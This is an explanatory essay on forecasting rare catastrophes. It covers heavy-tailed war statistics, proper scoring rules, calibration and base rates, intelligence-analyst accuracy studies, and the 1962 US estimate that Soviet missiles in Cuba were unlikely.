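# Forecasting catastrophic events: tail risks and overconfident consensus

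## What a tail-risk forecast is and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting catastrophic events means estimating the probability of a rare and very damaging outcome, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, a war as deadly as the Second World War, or a pandemic that kills a large share of humanity. Governments ask their intelligence services for these forecasts, and researchers ask expert panels and participants in forecasting tournaments, who compete on accuracy. In recent years some have also asked for forecasts of catastrophes caused by advanced AI systems. An estimate that is too low leaves people unprepared, while one that is too high wastes money and damages credibility when no disaster comes. Good estimates are also hard to tell from bad ones, because most of these events have happened once or never.

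Nobody can check a forecast unless it gives a probability for a clearly described event. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how, in 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote their report had expected readers to understand this as "not too good". Kennedy allegedly took it to mean a higher chance than that, and the invasion failed.

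### Two meanings of tail risk

Tail risk is the risk of an outcome that is improbable but very damaging. Writers use the term for two quantities that behave differently.

A tail-risk forecast can give the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as whether any state will use a nuclear weapon in war this year. That forecast is a single percentage, and the outcome is known by the end of the year. A tail-risk forecast can also describe the far end of a distribution of sizes, such as how many people a war will kill if one begins, and how much of the total danger lies in the few worst cases. This kind of forecast has to spread probability over every possible size.

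The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the largest, the Second World War, killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many, according to the records used in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025). A forecaster who predicts only whether a war will start does not distinguish between them. Clauset and colleagues point out that one war that kills 500,000 people is clearly worse than ten that kill 5,000 each.

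In a heavy-tailed distribution, the few largest outcomes account for much of the total or the average. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) fits a power law to the larger wars, in which the probability of a war that kills x people is proportional to x^(−1.53). Under that exponent, about three in ten of the wars that pass any given size also pass ten times that size. Clauset illustrates power laws with the heights of Americans. If heights followed one with the real average of 1.7 metres, some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. The average of a small sample would therefore be badly misleading unless it included one of the very tall people. With an exponent below 2, the mathematical average is infinite, but average deaths per war must be finite because the number of people is finite. *On the statistical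 properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), which covers 565 conflicts over two thousand years, makes the same correction. Casualties appear at first to have no finite mean, but the true mean is finite, and estimates of it have to allow for wars larger than any on record.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, calculates the error that results from using the probability of a large event to estimate its expected loss. Someone who knows the probability that a war will kill more than K people, say a million, may multiply that probability by K and take the product as the expected loss from wars that large. The true expected loss also depends on how far the deaths exceed K. With thin tails, as in the bell curve, the ratio of the true expected loss to this estimate approaches 1 as K grows, because an event that passes a very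 high threshold usually only just passes it. Under a power law, the ratio instead approaches a/(a − 1), where a is the exponent of the power law minus one. At a = 1.15, Taleb's illustrative value, the true expected loss is 7.7 times the estimate. For the wars Clauset studied, a is only 0.53, so the ratio has no finite value.

Taleb concludes from this that calibration on yes-or-no questions is "an academic exercise" outside narrow bets. That seems too strong, because the probability that someone will use a nuclear weapon this year is worth knowing even if nobody can say how many people would die. But even an accurate probability does not by itself measure the danger. For example, Clauset calculates that if the process that generates wars has not changed since 1823, the chance of at least one war as large as the Second World War in a hundred years is 43%. That 43% includes both wars that would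 kill 17 million soldiers and wars that would kill several times as many.

### Calibration, overconfidence and base rates

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. The same standard applies to ranges, so an 80% interval should contain the true value 80% of the time on average (Raftery, 2014, *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*).

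Overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the results justify. An early example comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecaster had given rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained half the time. For rare disasters the costly form of overconfidence sits at the other end of the scale, where people say 1% about things that happen 5% of the time. (Tests of political experts and of national-security officials have found overconfidence there too.)

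Forecasts usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have occurred in the past. The forecaster calculates it from a reference class, the set of past cases they count as similar. The choice of class can determine the answer. Clauset's data contain 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, or about one new war every two years. If the class includes only wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the rate was one every 6.2 years up to 1939 and one every 12.8 years from 1940 on. If it includes only wars as large as the Second World War, there is one case in 181 years. A narrower class is closer to the question that worries people but contains far less data.

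### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, so that lower is better. Let p be the forecast probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the two rules that forecasting platforms use most:

Brier score = (p − y)²

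Logarithmic score = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Suppose that one forecaster gives an event 1% and another gives it 20%.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

The 1% forecaster does slightly better on both scores if nothing happens and worse on both if the event happens, by a much wider margin on the logarithmic score. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1 on this scale, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and a forecast of exactly 0% for an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty.

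Published Brier scores use two different scales, so they aren't always directly comparable. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, both "rain" and "no rain", so a yes-or-no forecast gets twice the penalty shown above and the worst possible score is 2. Even specialists mix the two scales. Mellers and colleagues define the score as the sum over outcomes, but their worked example uses the single-outcome version, with scores of 0.16 and 0.36 for a 60% forecast. Their formula gives 0.32 and 0.72.

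Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging", that is, by reporting something other than what they believed. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q and reports p. The expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, so the expected penalty is smallest when p = q. A rule under which forecasters do best by reporting exactly what they believe is called a strictly proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is another example. The absolute difference between p and y is a more obvious penalty, but it is not proper. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), so a forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance does best by reporting 0%, which makes this penalty especially unsuitable for forecasting rare disasters.

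The true probability is the best report under any proper score, but proper scores can differ in how they rank two wrong reports. Suppose the true probability of the event in the table is 8%. Over many repetitions, the forecaster who said 1% gets the better Brier score on average, because 1 is nearer to 8 than 20 is. The forecaster who said 20% gets the better logarithmic score on average, because the rare large penalties for saying 1% outweigh the frequent small ones for saying 20%. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that these differences in ranking persist even with unlimited data, so choosing a score also means deciding which errors count as serious.

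A forecaster needs more than calibration to score well. In one of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.42 on the two-outcome scale. The actual forecasts, which gave higher probabilities when it rained, scored better, at 0.19. Meteorologists therefore split the average score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for discrimination (telling the occasions apart) and a remainder for how uncertain the weather was. Someone who says "1%" about nuclear war every January may be well calibrated and still give no warning in the year war breaks out.

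### What one outcome can show

A forecast of 5% implies that the event will happen one time in twenty. The forecast may have been right even if the event happens, and may have been far too low or far too high even if it does not.

A single outcome can shift the odds between rival forecasts. In the example above, the event is 20 times as probable under the 20% forecast as under the 1% forecast, so its occurrence is strong evidence for the 20% forecast. A year without the event is 0.99/0.80 = 1.24 times as probable under the 1% forecast as under the 20% forecast, which is weak evidence for the 1% forecast. It takes about fourteen such years to offset the evidence from one event.

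Many forecasts together are a better test of a forecaster than a single one. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, and those forecasts are right, about five of the events should occur. Eleven or more would occur only about 1% of the time, and none at all less than 1% of the time, so either result would be strong evidence against the forecaster. A hundred forecasts of 0.1% are nearly useless as a test, because the most likely result is that none of the events occurs, whether the true probability is 0.1% or a good deal higher.

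### The rule of three

Silence does carry some information, and a short derivation shows how much. Suppose that there have been n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of the event, and that the event has never occurred. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher value would make the silence more surprising still:

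(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for roughly eighty years, which gives an upper bound of about 3.7% on the annual risk. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 years without nuclear use, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000. The eighty-year record is compatible with an annual risk of 3% and with one of 0.003%, and nothing in it favours the middle of that range. The derivation also assumes that years are independent and equally risky, but a year of crisis between nuclear powers is more dangerous than a calm one, and one crisis can lead to another.

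### The IARPA tournaments

Building a forecasting track record within a working lifetime requires many questions that resolve soon. Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded such a record through its *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* programme. The programme's aim was to find better ways to elicit, weight and combine probability judgments, and to test them against real events. Five university-led teams answered IARPA's questions on subjects such as the price of oil, clashes in the East China Sea and the next president of Russia, and IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score.

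The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, won each year. It gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions. At the end of each year it placed its most accurate 2% in elite teams and called them superforecasters. They did not drift back towards the average the following year, which is evidence against the sceptics' view that the label would reward luck. Mellers and colleagues report mean Brier scores of 0.093 for superforecasters, 0.136 for trained teams and 0.189 for untrained individuals. IARPA (2017) later released the data publicly.

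The tournaments made it normal to ask forecasters for a probability, wait for the outcome, and publish the score. They scored only questions that resolved while the tournament ran, so a superforecaster is someone with a proven record on short-range questions. The tournaments could not test whether this skill carries over to a one-in-a-thousand disaster or to the next hundred years.

### Consensus estimates and aggregate forecasts

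A group can produce a single forecast by consensus or by aggregation. A consensus estimate is a judgment that the group issues in its own name after its members have discussed and agreed on it, as an intelligence service does in a formal assessment. An aggregate forecast is a number computed from separate individual forecasts, even if the forecasters discussed the question first. Members of the Good Judgment teams talked a great deal, which improved their forecasts, but they still gave their own probabilities. Those probabilities showed how far the members disagreed, which an agreed text may not record.

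Someone has to choose the formula for combining forecasts, and the choice matters a lot when probabilities are small. Suppose that five forecasters say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The mean is 7.6% and the median is 5%. The Good Judgment Project's most successful method converted each probability to odds, averaged the logarithms of the odds, and multiplied the result by a factor that the team estimated from the data. Without the factor, the five forecasts combine to 4.7%. With a factor of 1.5, chosen here only for illustration, they combine to 1.1%. The reasoning is that each person has only part of the group's information, so the plain average is too close to 50%, and a factor above 1 corrects this by moving it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. The method won on tournament questions, but for a rare disaster it can reduce the group's estimate by three quarters or more without any forecaster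 having changed their own.

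## How often near-certain experts are wrong

National-security officials who say they are 90% sure that something is true are right little more than half the time, at least when they answer quickly and alone. Friedman (2025) reports this in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, using the largest public collection of such officials' probability judgments. Studies of intelligence services' written reports have had mixed results, and one found that analysts were not confident enough.

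### A survey of 1,894 officials

Between 2015 and 2023, surveys at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College and two similar institutions in Canada and Norway collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. About three quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most cohorts more than 90% of the students took part, which limited self-selection by people who enjoy this kind of exercise.

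In each survey, respondents estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most of the statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and respondents were told not to look up the answers. Only 2,546 of the judgments were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Respondents were more overconfident on the forecasts, though those questions may have been harder.

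Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong in more than a quarter of 6,835 cases. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were also overconfident, but much less so. Events they rated 95% likely happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials.

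The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.250. About 68% of the officials did worse than that, and 16% did worse than 0.335, the average score for random numbers. The officials did know something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their certainty cancelled out the value of that knowledge. If 57% of a set of statements are true, answering 90% each time gives an average score of 0.354, while answering 57% gives 0.245. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better by being less certain on every answer.

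The officials were also biased towards false positives, meaning they were more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. The gap between stated and actual frequency was 33 percentage points for the 90% answers and 22 points for the 10% answers. To rule out an accident of wording, Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its opposite. For example, half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% on 244 of them.

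One explanation is that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. Friedman therefore recommends estimating several possibilities side by side, which might have helped the US analysts who mistook Iraq's aluminium tubes for centrifuge parts in 2002. If this explanation is right, a group asked for the chance of war will probably judge war more likely than a group asked for the chance of peace.

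Officials became less overconfident after spending about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier cohorts had been. The 689 officials randomly chosen to read this before the survey had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not read it (lower is better). Nearly all of the gain came from giving less extreme answers. But 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Calibration training normally gives people feedback on their own answers and then tests them again, but these officials took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

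### Words of estimative probability

Intelligence reports have mostly expressed probability in words. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed judgment of the US intelligence agencies, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that he had meant odds of 65 to 35 for an attack, and that a senior State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had worked on the text with him and agreed on the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

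Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, then drew up a chart that tied a few phrases to numbers:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent and a colleague wanted to reserve "possible", without a modifier, for events whose odds analysts could not estimate. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the precision was bogus, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. But the problem he had noticed was real. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about other expressions.

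The US agencies later adopted a recommended list of seven steps, from "remote" to "almost certainly". Friedman had some officials answer with these terms, producing 13,480 judgments. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. The first result is clearly overconfidence. The second is harder to interpret, because the terms had no exact definitions and 12% is just inside the range Kent allowed for "almost certainly not".

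Neither vocabulary is much use for forecasting catastrophes. The lowest phrase on Kent's chart covers roughly 2% to 12%, with only impossibility below it. An analyst who thinks a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening this year has no phrase to distinguish that from a one-in-twenty chance.

### Forecasts in real intelligence reports

Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. The best evidence comes from a Canadian unit that did. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts made by fifteen Middle East and Africa analysts between 2005 and 2011. The analysts included numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports, but not in the versions that policy makers read.

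These forecasts were very good, with about 94% on the right side of 50% and an average Brier score of 0.074. When the analysts erred, they were mostly too cautious. Mandel and Barnes tried a correction that used only values on the unit's own scale, treating forecasts of 75% as 90% and forecasts of 90% as 100%. This reduced the typical gap between forecasts and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The study left out forecasts too vague to be given a number, but counting those as 50% raised the Brier score only to 0.097.

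US estimates of which countries wanted nuclear weapons have a less consistent record. Miller (2021) finds in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* that close to 80% of the testable judgments from 1957 to 1966 were correct, but accuracy improved sharply over the period. According to Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, 14 judgments in the 1957 and 1958 estimates rated a statement 100% likely to be true, and only 6 of them were right. Most of the errors in those years were false alarms about countries such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden. Between 1960 and 1966, 29 of the 31 judgments at 100% were right.

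For countries that US intelligence had identified as targets in 1958, the specialists' Brier score improved from 0.520 in the first period to 0.065 in the second. Someone who knew only the base rate in each period would have scored 0.243 and 0.230, so the specialists began far worse than the base rate and ended far better. Miller credits learning from early failures. Other explanations seem weaker, because the timing does not fit staff turnover well, the first US spy satellites mostly photographed other countries, and the later estimates were no vaguer than the earlier ones. Over the whole decade, 3 of the 36 judgments that something had no chance of being true were wrong.

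*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 US reports published between 2012 and 2014. Each report gave the consensus of analysts from several agencies. The reports expressed probability in words, so five experienced analysts read them and wrote down the probability that each report seemed to imply. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' numbers differed by 50 percentage points or more, much as the Board's had in 1951.

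As readers interpreted them, the reports overstated the chance that events would happen. Readers put the probability of 24 events at about 70%, and 8 of them occurred. They put another 29 at about 30%, and only one occurred. Forecasts from a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where staff bet points on the same questions, were closer to the outcomes. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, disputes that comparison. The readers' numbers may differ from what the reports' writers meant, so some of the error may come from the readers' interpretation.

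### Why quick surveys and reviewed reports may differ

An analyst wrote each Canadian forecast, usually consulted other experts, and had to defend it to a manager who had the final say. Mandel and Barnes suggest that answering to sceptical readers made the analysts careful. This fits their finding that the analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policy makers. The officials in Friedman's surveys had much less at stake. Friedman presents his results as a measure of intuition, and argues that intuition still matters because first impressions shape later analysis and leaders often decide without much analysis.

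The questions also differed. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own region and had some choice over what to forecast, while the surveys covered topics from refugee numbers to oil exports. People tend to be more overconfident on harder questions, which might explain part of the gap. Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions explain their result, because their analysts were more underconfident on the harder ones. This does not rule out that explanation, since even the harder questions were ones that specialists had chosen to answer.

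Review does not guarantee good calibration. The US reports that Stastny and Lehner studied were consensus products, and so were the failed proliferation estimates of the 1950s. The two largest studies give opposite advice on how to correct a judgment of 90%. Friedman would move it most of the way to 60%, while Mandel and Barnes's Canadian correction would move it to 100%. An organisation therefore needs its own record before it can tell which way to correct, and Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations against copying their correction without studying their own forecasts first.

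### Correcting a forecast of a rare disaster

Friedman advises officials who think something unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40% than to 10%. That estimate would be far too high for a rare catastrophe. If the chance of nuclear use had been 40% in every year since 1945, the probability of eighty years without it would be 0.6^80, or about two in a billion billion. Even at 10% a year, that probability would be about 1 in 4,600.

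Moving towards 50% helps when about half of the statements are true. That was so by design in the paired questions, where one statement in each pair had to be true (apart from ties). In general, someone who knows nothing about the individual cases gets the best average Brier score by stating the base rate. Overconfident forecasters give too much weight to what they think they know about a case. The remedy is to move them part of the way back to where they would be without that knowledge. For an original forecast p and a base rate b, this gives

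corrected forecast = b + k(p − b), with k between 0 and 1

The 99 US forecasts allow a rough test because only 18 of the events occurred. Stastny and Lehner report the results in 20-point bands, so the scores below treat each forecast as the middle of its band.

| Treatment of the 99 forecasts | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the readers understood them | 0.223 |
| Moved halfway towards 50% | 0.222 |
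| Moved halfway towards 18% | 0.156 |
| 18% for every event | 0.149 |

Moving the forecasts towards 50% barely reduced the penalty, while moving them towards the base rate reduced it by nearly a third. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody could have known the 18% base rate in advance. But a forecaster who had guessed a base rate of 30% and moved halfway towards it would still have scored about 0.175.

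The difference is much greater for rare events. Suppose that a catastrophe has a base rate of 0.5% a year:

| Original forecast | Halfway towards 50% | Halfway towards 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.05% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 25.5% | 0.75% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 2.75% |

Adjusting forecasts towards 50% gives roughly the same useless answer whatever the forecaster thought. Moving them towards the base rate instead raises the lowest forecast and lowers the other two, so being less confident about a rare disaster can mean lowering the estimate. This method needs a base rate, and the record for nuclear war is too short to narrow that down much.

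The Canadian correction fails here in the opposite way. It turns 10% into 0%, and one of the unit's 10% forecasts was about whether either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The unit's scale had no step between 0% and 10%, so the unit could not record a 1% risk. That did little harm to the average score, because the forecast events were not rare. Mandel and Barnes report an outcome variance of 0.240, which equals b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened, so either 40% or 60% of them happened.

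How often statements rated 10% likely turn out to be true depends on how many of the statements were true to begin with, so the survey's figure of 32% can't be applied directly to rare disasters. Suppose that half of the statements in the survey were true. Then for every 68 false statements that the officials rated at 10%, they gave the same rating to 32 true ones. If they used the rating in the same way on a set with 99 false statements for every true one, they would give it to about 210 false statements for every true one. Only about 0.5% of the statements rated at 10% would then be true, so the officials' estimates for those statements would be about twenty times too high, instead of three times too low as in the survey.

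Officials would presumably give lower numbers if they knew they were being asked about catastrophes, but Friedman's surveys do not measure how much lower. The bias towards false positives would raise such estimates, while unjustified certainty that something cannot happen would lower them. The surveys cannot show which effect is larger for events that almost never occur.

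## The 1962 estimate that missiles in Cuba were unlikely

On 19 September 1962 the US intelligence agencies agreed, in Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The first missiles had probably reached the island between four and twelve days earlier. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed a launch site, and the Cuban missile crisis followed. The estimate was about escalation, a step by a party to a conflict that raises its violence, scope or stakes.

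### A unanimous judgment

Soviet ships had been carrying arms and technicians to Cuba in unprecedented numbers since July. The agencies concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They accepted that placing medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But they thought it was more likely to build a submarine base there, and called either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

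The agencies' conclusions contained no numerical probability. Sherman Kent ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which drafted the text. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), he described the judgment as "highly unlikely". The nearest phrase on Kent's chart is "almost certainly not", or roughly 2% to 12%. The calculations below use 5%, although nobody knows what number the agencies would have given.

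An estimate like this went through at least eight stages of work and review. The intelligence branches of the military and the State Department supplied research, Kent's staff wrote a draft, and the agencies went over it together in a series of meetings. The agency heads, sitting as the US Intelligence Board, then approved it.

Reviewers had a chance to object. *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (Absher, 2009) describes a meeting that Kent held just before the draft went to the heads of the agencies. Absher was one of the office's two Latin America analysts at the time. Kent told the staff that John McCone, the director of central intelligence, believed the missiles were coming, and asked each person by name for an opinion. Nobody agreed with McCone. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), an internal review written that November, found no dissents and no major disagreements over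 the final draft. But the reviewers all worked from much the same reports and the same picture of Soviet policy, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent reviewers would have been.

### What the agencies knew on 19 September

The CIA's files held 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, and every one was false or a misreading of something else. Some informants had described missiles before the Soviet Union had sent Cuba any weapons. In August 1962 the Soviets began to install SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles. Untrained observers had trouble telling these from missiles that could hit the United States, so the reports became harder to interpret.

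The useful reports came a few days too late for the estimate, as Lehman's chronology shows:

| Event | Date | When Washington learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| First large missile equipment probably lands at the port of Mariel | 7 or 8 September | Worked out afterwards |
| Observer in Havana sees a convoy with long canvas-covered objects | 12 September | 21 September |
| Observer sees a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal | 17 September | 27 September |
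| Heads of agencies approve the estimate | 19 September | |
| U-2 photographs a launch site near San Cristóbal | 14 October | 15 October |

The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports that might have referred to the missiles. Kent thought that at most two or three should have made analysts reconsider, and that none had arrived in time.

Kent also claimed that aerial photographs taken in September had repeatedly proved ground observers wrong. Absher disputes this because no U-2 photographed western or central Cuba between 5 September and the day the agencies approved the estimate. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, feared losing a plane to the new SA-2s, and bad weather delayed the flights they did allow. Absher recalls that Kent's staff took the absence of missile photographs to mean that planes had looked and found nothing.

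Better coverage would probably not have changed the estimate, though. Lehman says a photograph might have shown missile equipment at San Cristóbal on 17 September at the earliest, two days before the estimate was approved. A U-2 flew that day, but cloud covered its targets. Kent was therefore right that the agencies had no direct evidence, even if they had looked less thoroughly than he thought.

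### Three premises and a shared assumption

Without direct evidence, the analysts had to reason about Soviet intentions. Their argument had three premises:

1. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and had not put such missiles even in their Eastern European satellites.
2. Soviet leaders understood that missiles in Cuba would provoke a dangerous American reaction.
3. The gain from the missiles did not justify that risk.

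It followed that deployment was unlikely.

The first premise described the record fairly, but the record was short. For illustration, if Soviet leaders had passed up ten comparable opportunities, the 95% upper bound on the chance that they would take the next one would still be 26%. The record also had a recent exception in August 1962, when six submarines with Soviet crews went on war patrol under nominal Indonesian command during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea. The Soviet Union had thus accepted some risk of fighting an American ally, though Lehman notes that the risk was far smaller than in Cuba. Lehman also faults the analysts for underweighting the speed of the Cuban build-up and the probability that Soviet personnel were manning the new sites.

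According to Absher, the Soviets planned to install 40 missiles in Cuba, which would have doubled the number that could reach the US mainland. In the body of the estimate, the drafters wrote that the Soviets might find such a move well worth defying the United States if they could get away with it. But the drafters rejected the possibility because they thought the Soviets would "almost certainly" expect a dangerous reaction.

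A simple calculation shows how much depended on that expectation. Let G be what Moscow gains if the United States accepts the missiles, L what it loses if the United States acts against them, and r the probability that Moscow itself gives to American action. Deployment then looks worthwhile in Moscow if

(1 − r)G > rL, or equivalently r < G/(G + L)

If the loss is four times as large as the gain, the threshold is 20%. A leader who puts r at 10% sends the missiles and one who puts it at 90% does not, even if both value the gain and the loss exactly as Washington did. The first premise has the same weakness. Earlier caution showed that Soviet leaders avoided risks they recognised, but analysts could learn little from it about what those leaders would do if they thought the risk was low.

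The whole conclusion therefore depended on Moscow reading American resolve as Washington did, but Nikita Khrushchev, who made the decision, read it differently. He planned to install the missiles in secret and tell President Kennedy about them after the November elections. He expected Kennedy to accept them, as the Soviet Union had accepted American missiles in Turkey. Historians of the estimate disagree about why he expected to succeed. Absher thinks that Khrushchev saw Kennedy as weak. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, follows the historian John Lewis Gaddis in holding that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared an invasion of Cuba, but believed that working missiles would deter one.

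Smith mainly criticizes the analysts for never testing this assumption. They pictured a Soviet leader who was, in effect, a Russian-speaking Western decision-maker who understood American opinion well. Smith calls the assumption undocumented, which is slightly unfair. The drafters stated it in the body of the estimate, though they did not work out what would follow if it was wrong.

On Kent's chart "almost certain" means about 93%. Suppose that the chance of deployment was 2% if Soviet leaders expected a dangerous reaction and 50% if they did not. The overall probability is then

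0.93 × 2% + 0.07 × 50% ≈ 5%

If the analysts had been only 70% sure of the Soviet expectation, the same calculation would have given 16%. The 2% and the 50% are invented, but similar figures give the same pattern. The final probability depends mostly on how sure the analysts were about one Soviet belief, about which they had little evidence.

Smith suggests that checking the assumption might have led Washington to tell the Soviets plainly how it felt about Castro's Cuba. By September this would probably have been too late to stop the deployment. The Soviet leadership had approved the plan in June, and Kennedy had already issued public warnings on 4 and 13 September. Those warnings perversely made the analysts in Kent's office more confident, because they knew how serious the president was and assumed Khrushchev knew too. Smith suggests more convincingly that a check could have led the analysts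 to state the assumption openly, so that readers could see what the forecast depended on.

### Kent's defence

Kent conceded that the estimate was wrong but denied that the analysts had reasoned badly. He argued that they had raised the possibility of missiles and checked it against the evidence, which did not support alarm. There was something in the thousands of reports to support almost any theory.

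Kent also saw no better alternative. Analysts could have declined to judge and listed everything the Soviets might do, which would have protected the analysts but been useless to planners. They could also have written a worst-case estimate, which lists the most harmful things an opponent could do and warns that it may do them all. Kent thought that readers of such estimates would either tire of false alarms and ignore the real one, or become frightened and adopt a drastically wrong policy. The 211 mistaken reports lend this objection some support, because an agency that had raised the alarm at each of them would have had little credibility left by September 1962.

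Kent's last argument was that no method can reliably predict an opponent's mistake. Analysts normally assume that a foreign leader is sane, consults advisers, understands his country's interests and is well informed. Kent said that estimates based on these assumptions had been right in hundreds of cases. The accurate proliferation estimates of 1960 to 1966 lend him some support. On 28 October, two weeks after the U-2 photographed the missiles, Khrushchev agreed to remove them. Kent took this as proof that Washington had correctly judged how the United States would react and that the Soviets had not.

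Critics told Kent that his analysts should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes. This exasperated Kent, because his Soviet specialists already tried to do that. Even if they had reasoned exactly like senior Soviet officials, they might have made the same forecast, because at least two of those officials expected the United States to react badly. Anastas Mikoyan, the first deputy prime minister, told Khrushchev in May that he doubted the Americans would accept the missiles. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, warned him of a "political explosion" in the United States.

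This argument is a strong defence of the analysts' failure to predict the deployment, but a weaker one of their calling it highly unlikely. Analysts who cannot foresee a particular blunder can still allow for how often leaders make them when estimating probabilities. Kent wrote that his office missed the decision "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". If so, the analysts had left out one of the main ways deployment could happen.

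### McCone's dissent

McCone based his suspicion on the SA-2 sites. They did not seem to be protecting airfields, so he concluded that they might be there to keep American planes from seeing something else. He raised the possibility of medium-range missiles at meetings in August, including one with Kennedy on 23 August. In September he kept sending warnings by cable from his honeymoon on the French Riviera. On 20 September, after reading the estimate's conclusions, he added that a missile base would give the Soviets a valuable bargaining position in other disputes, and that they might take an unexpected risk to get it.

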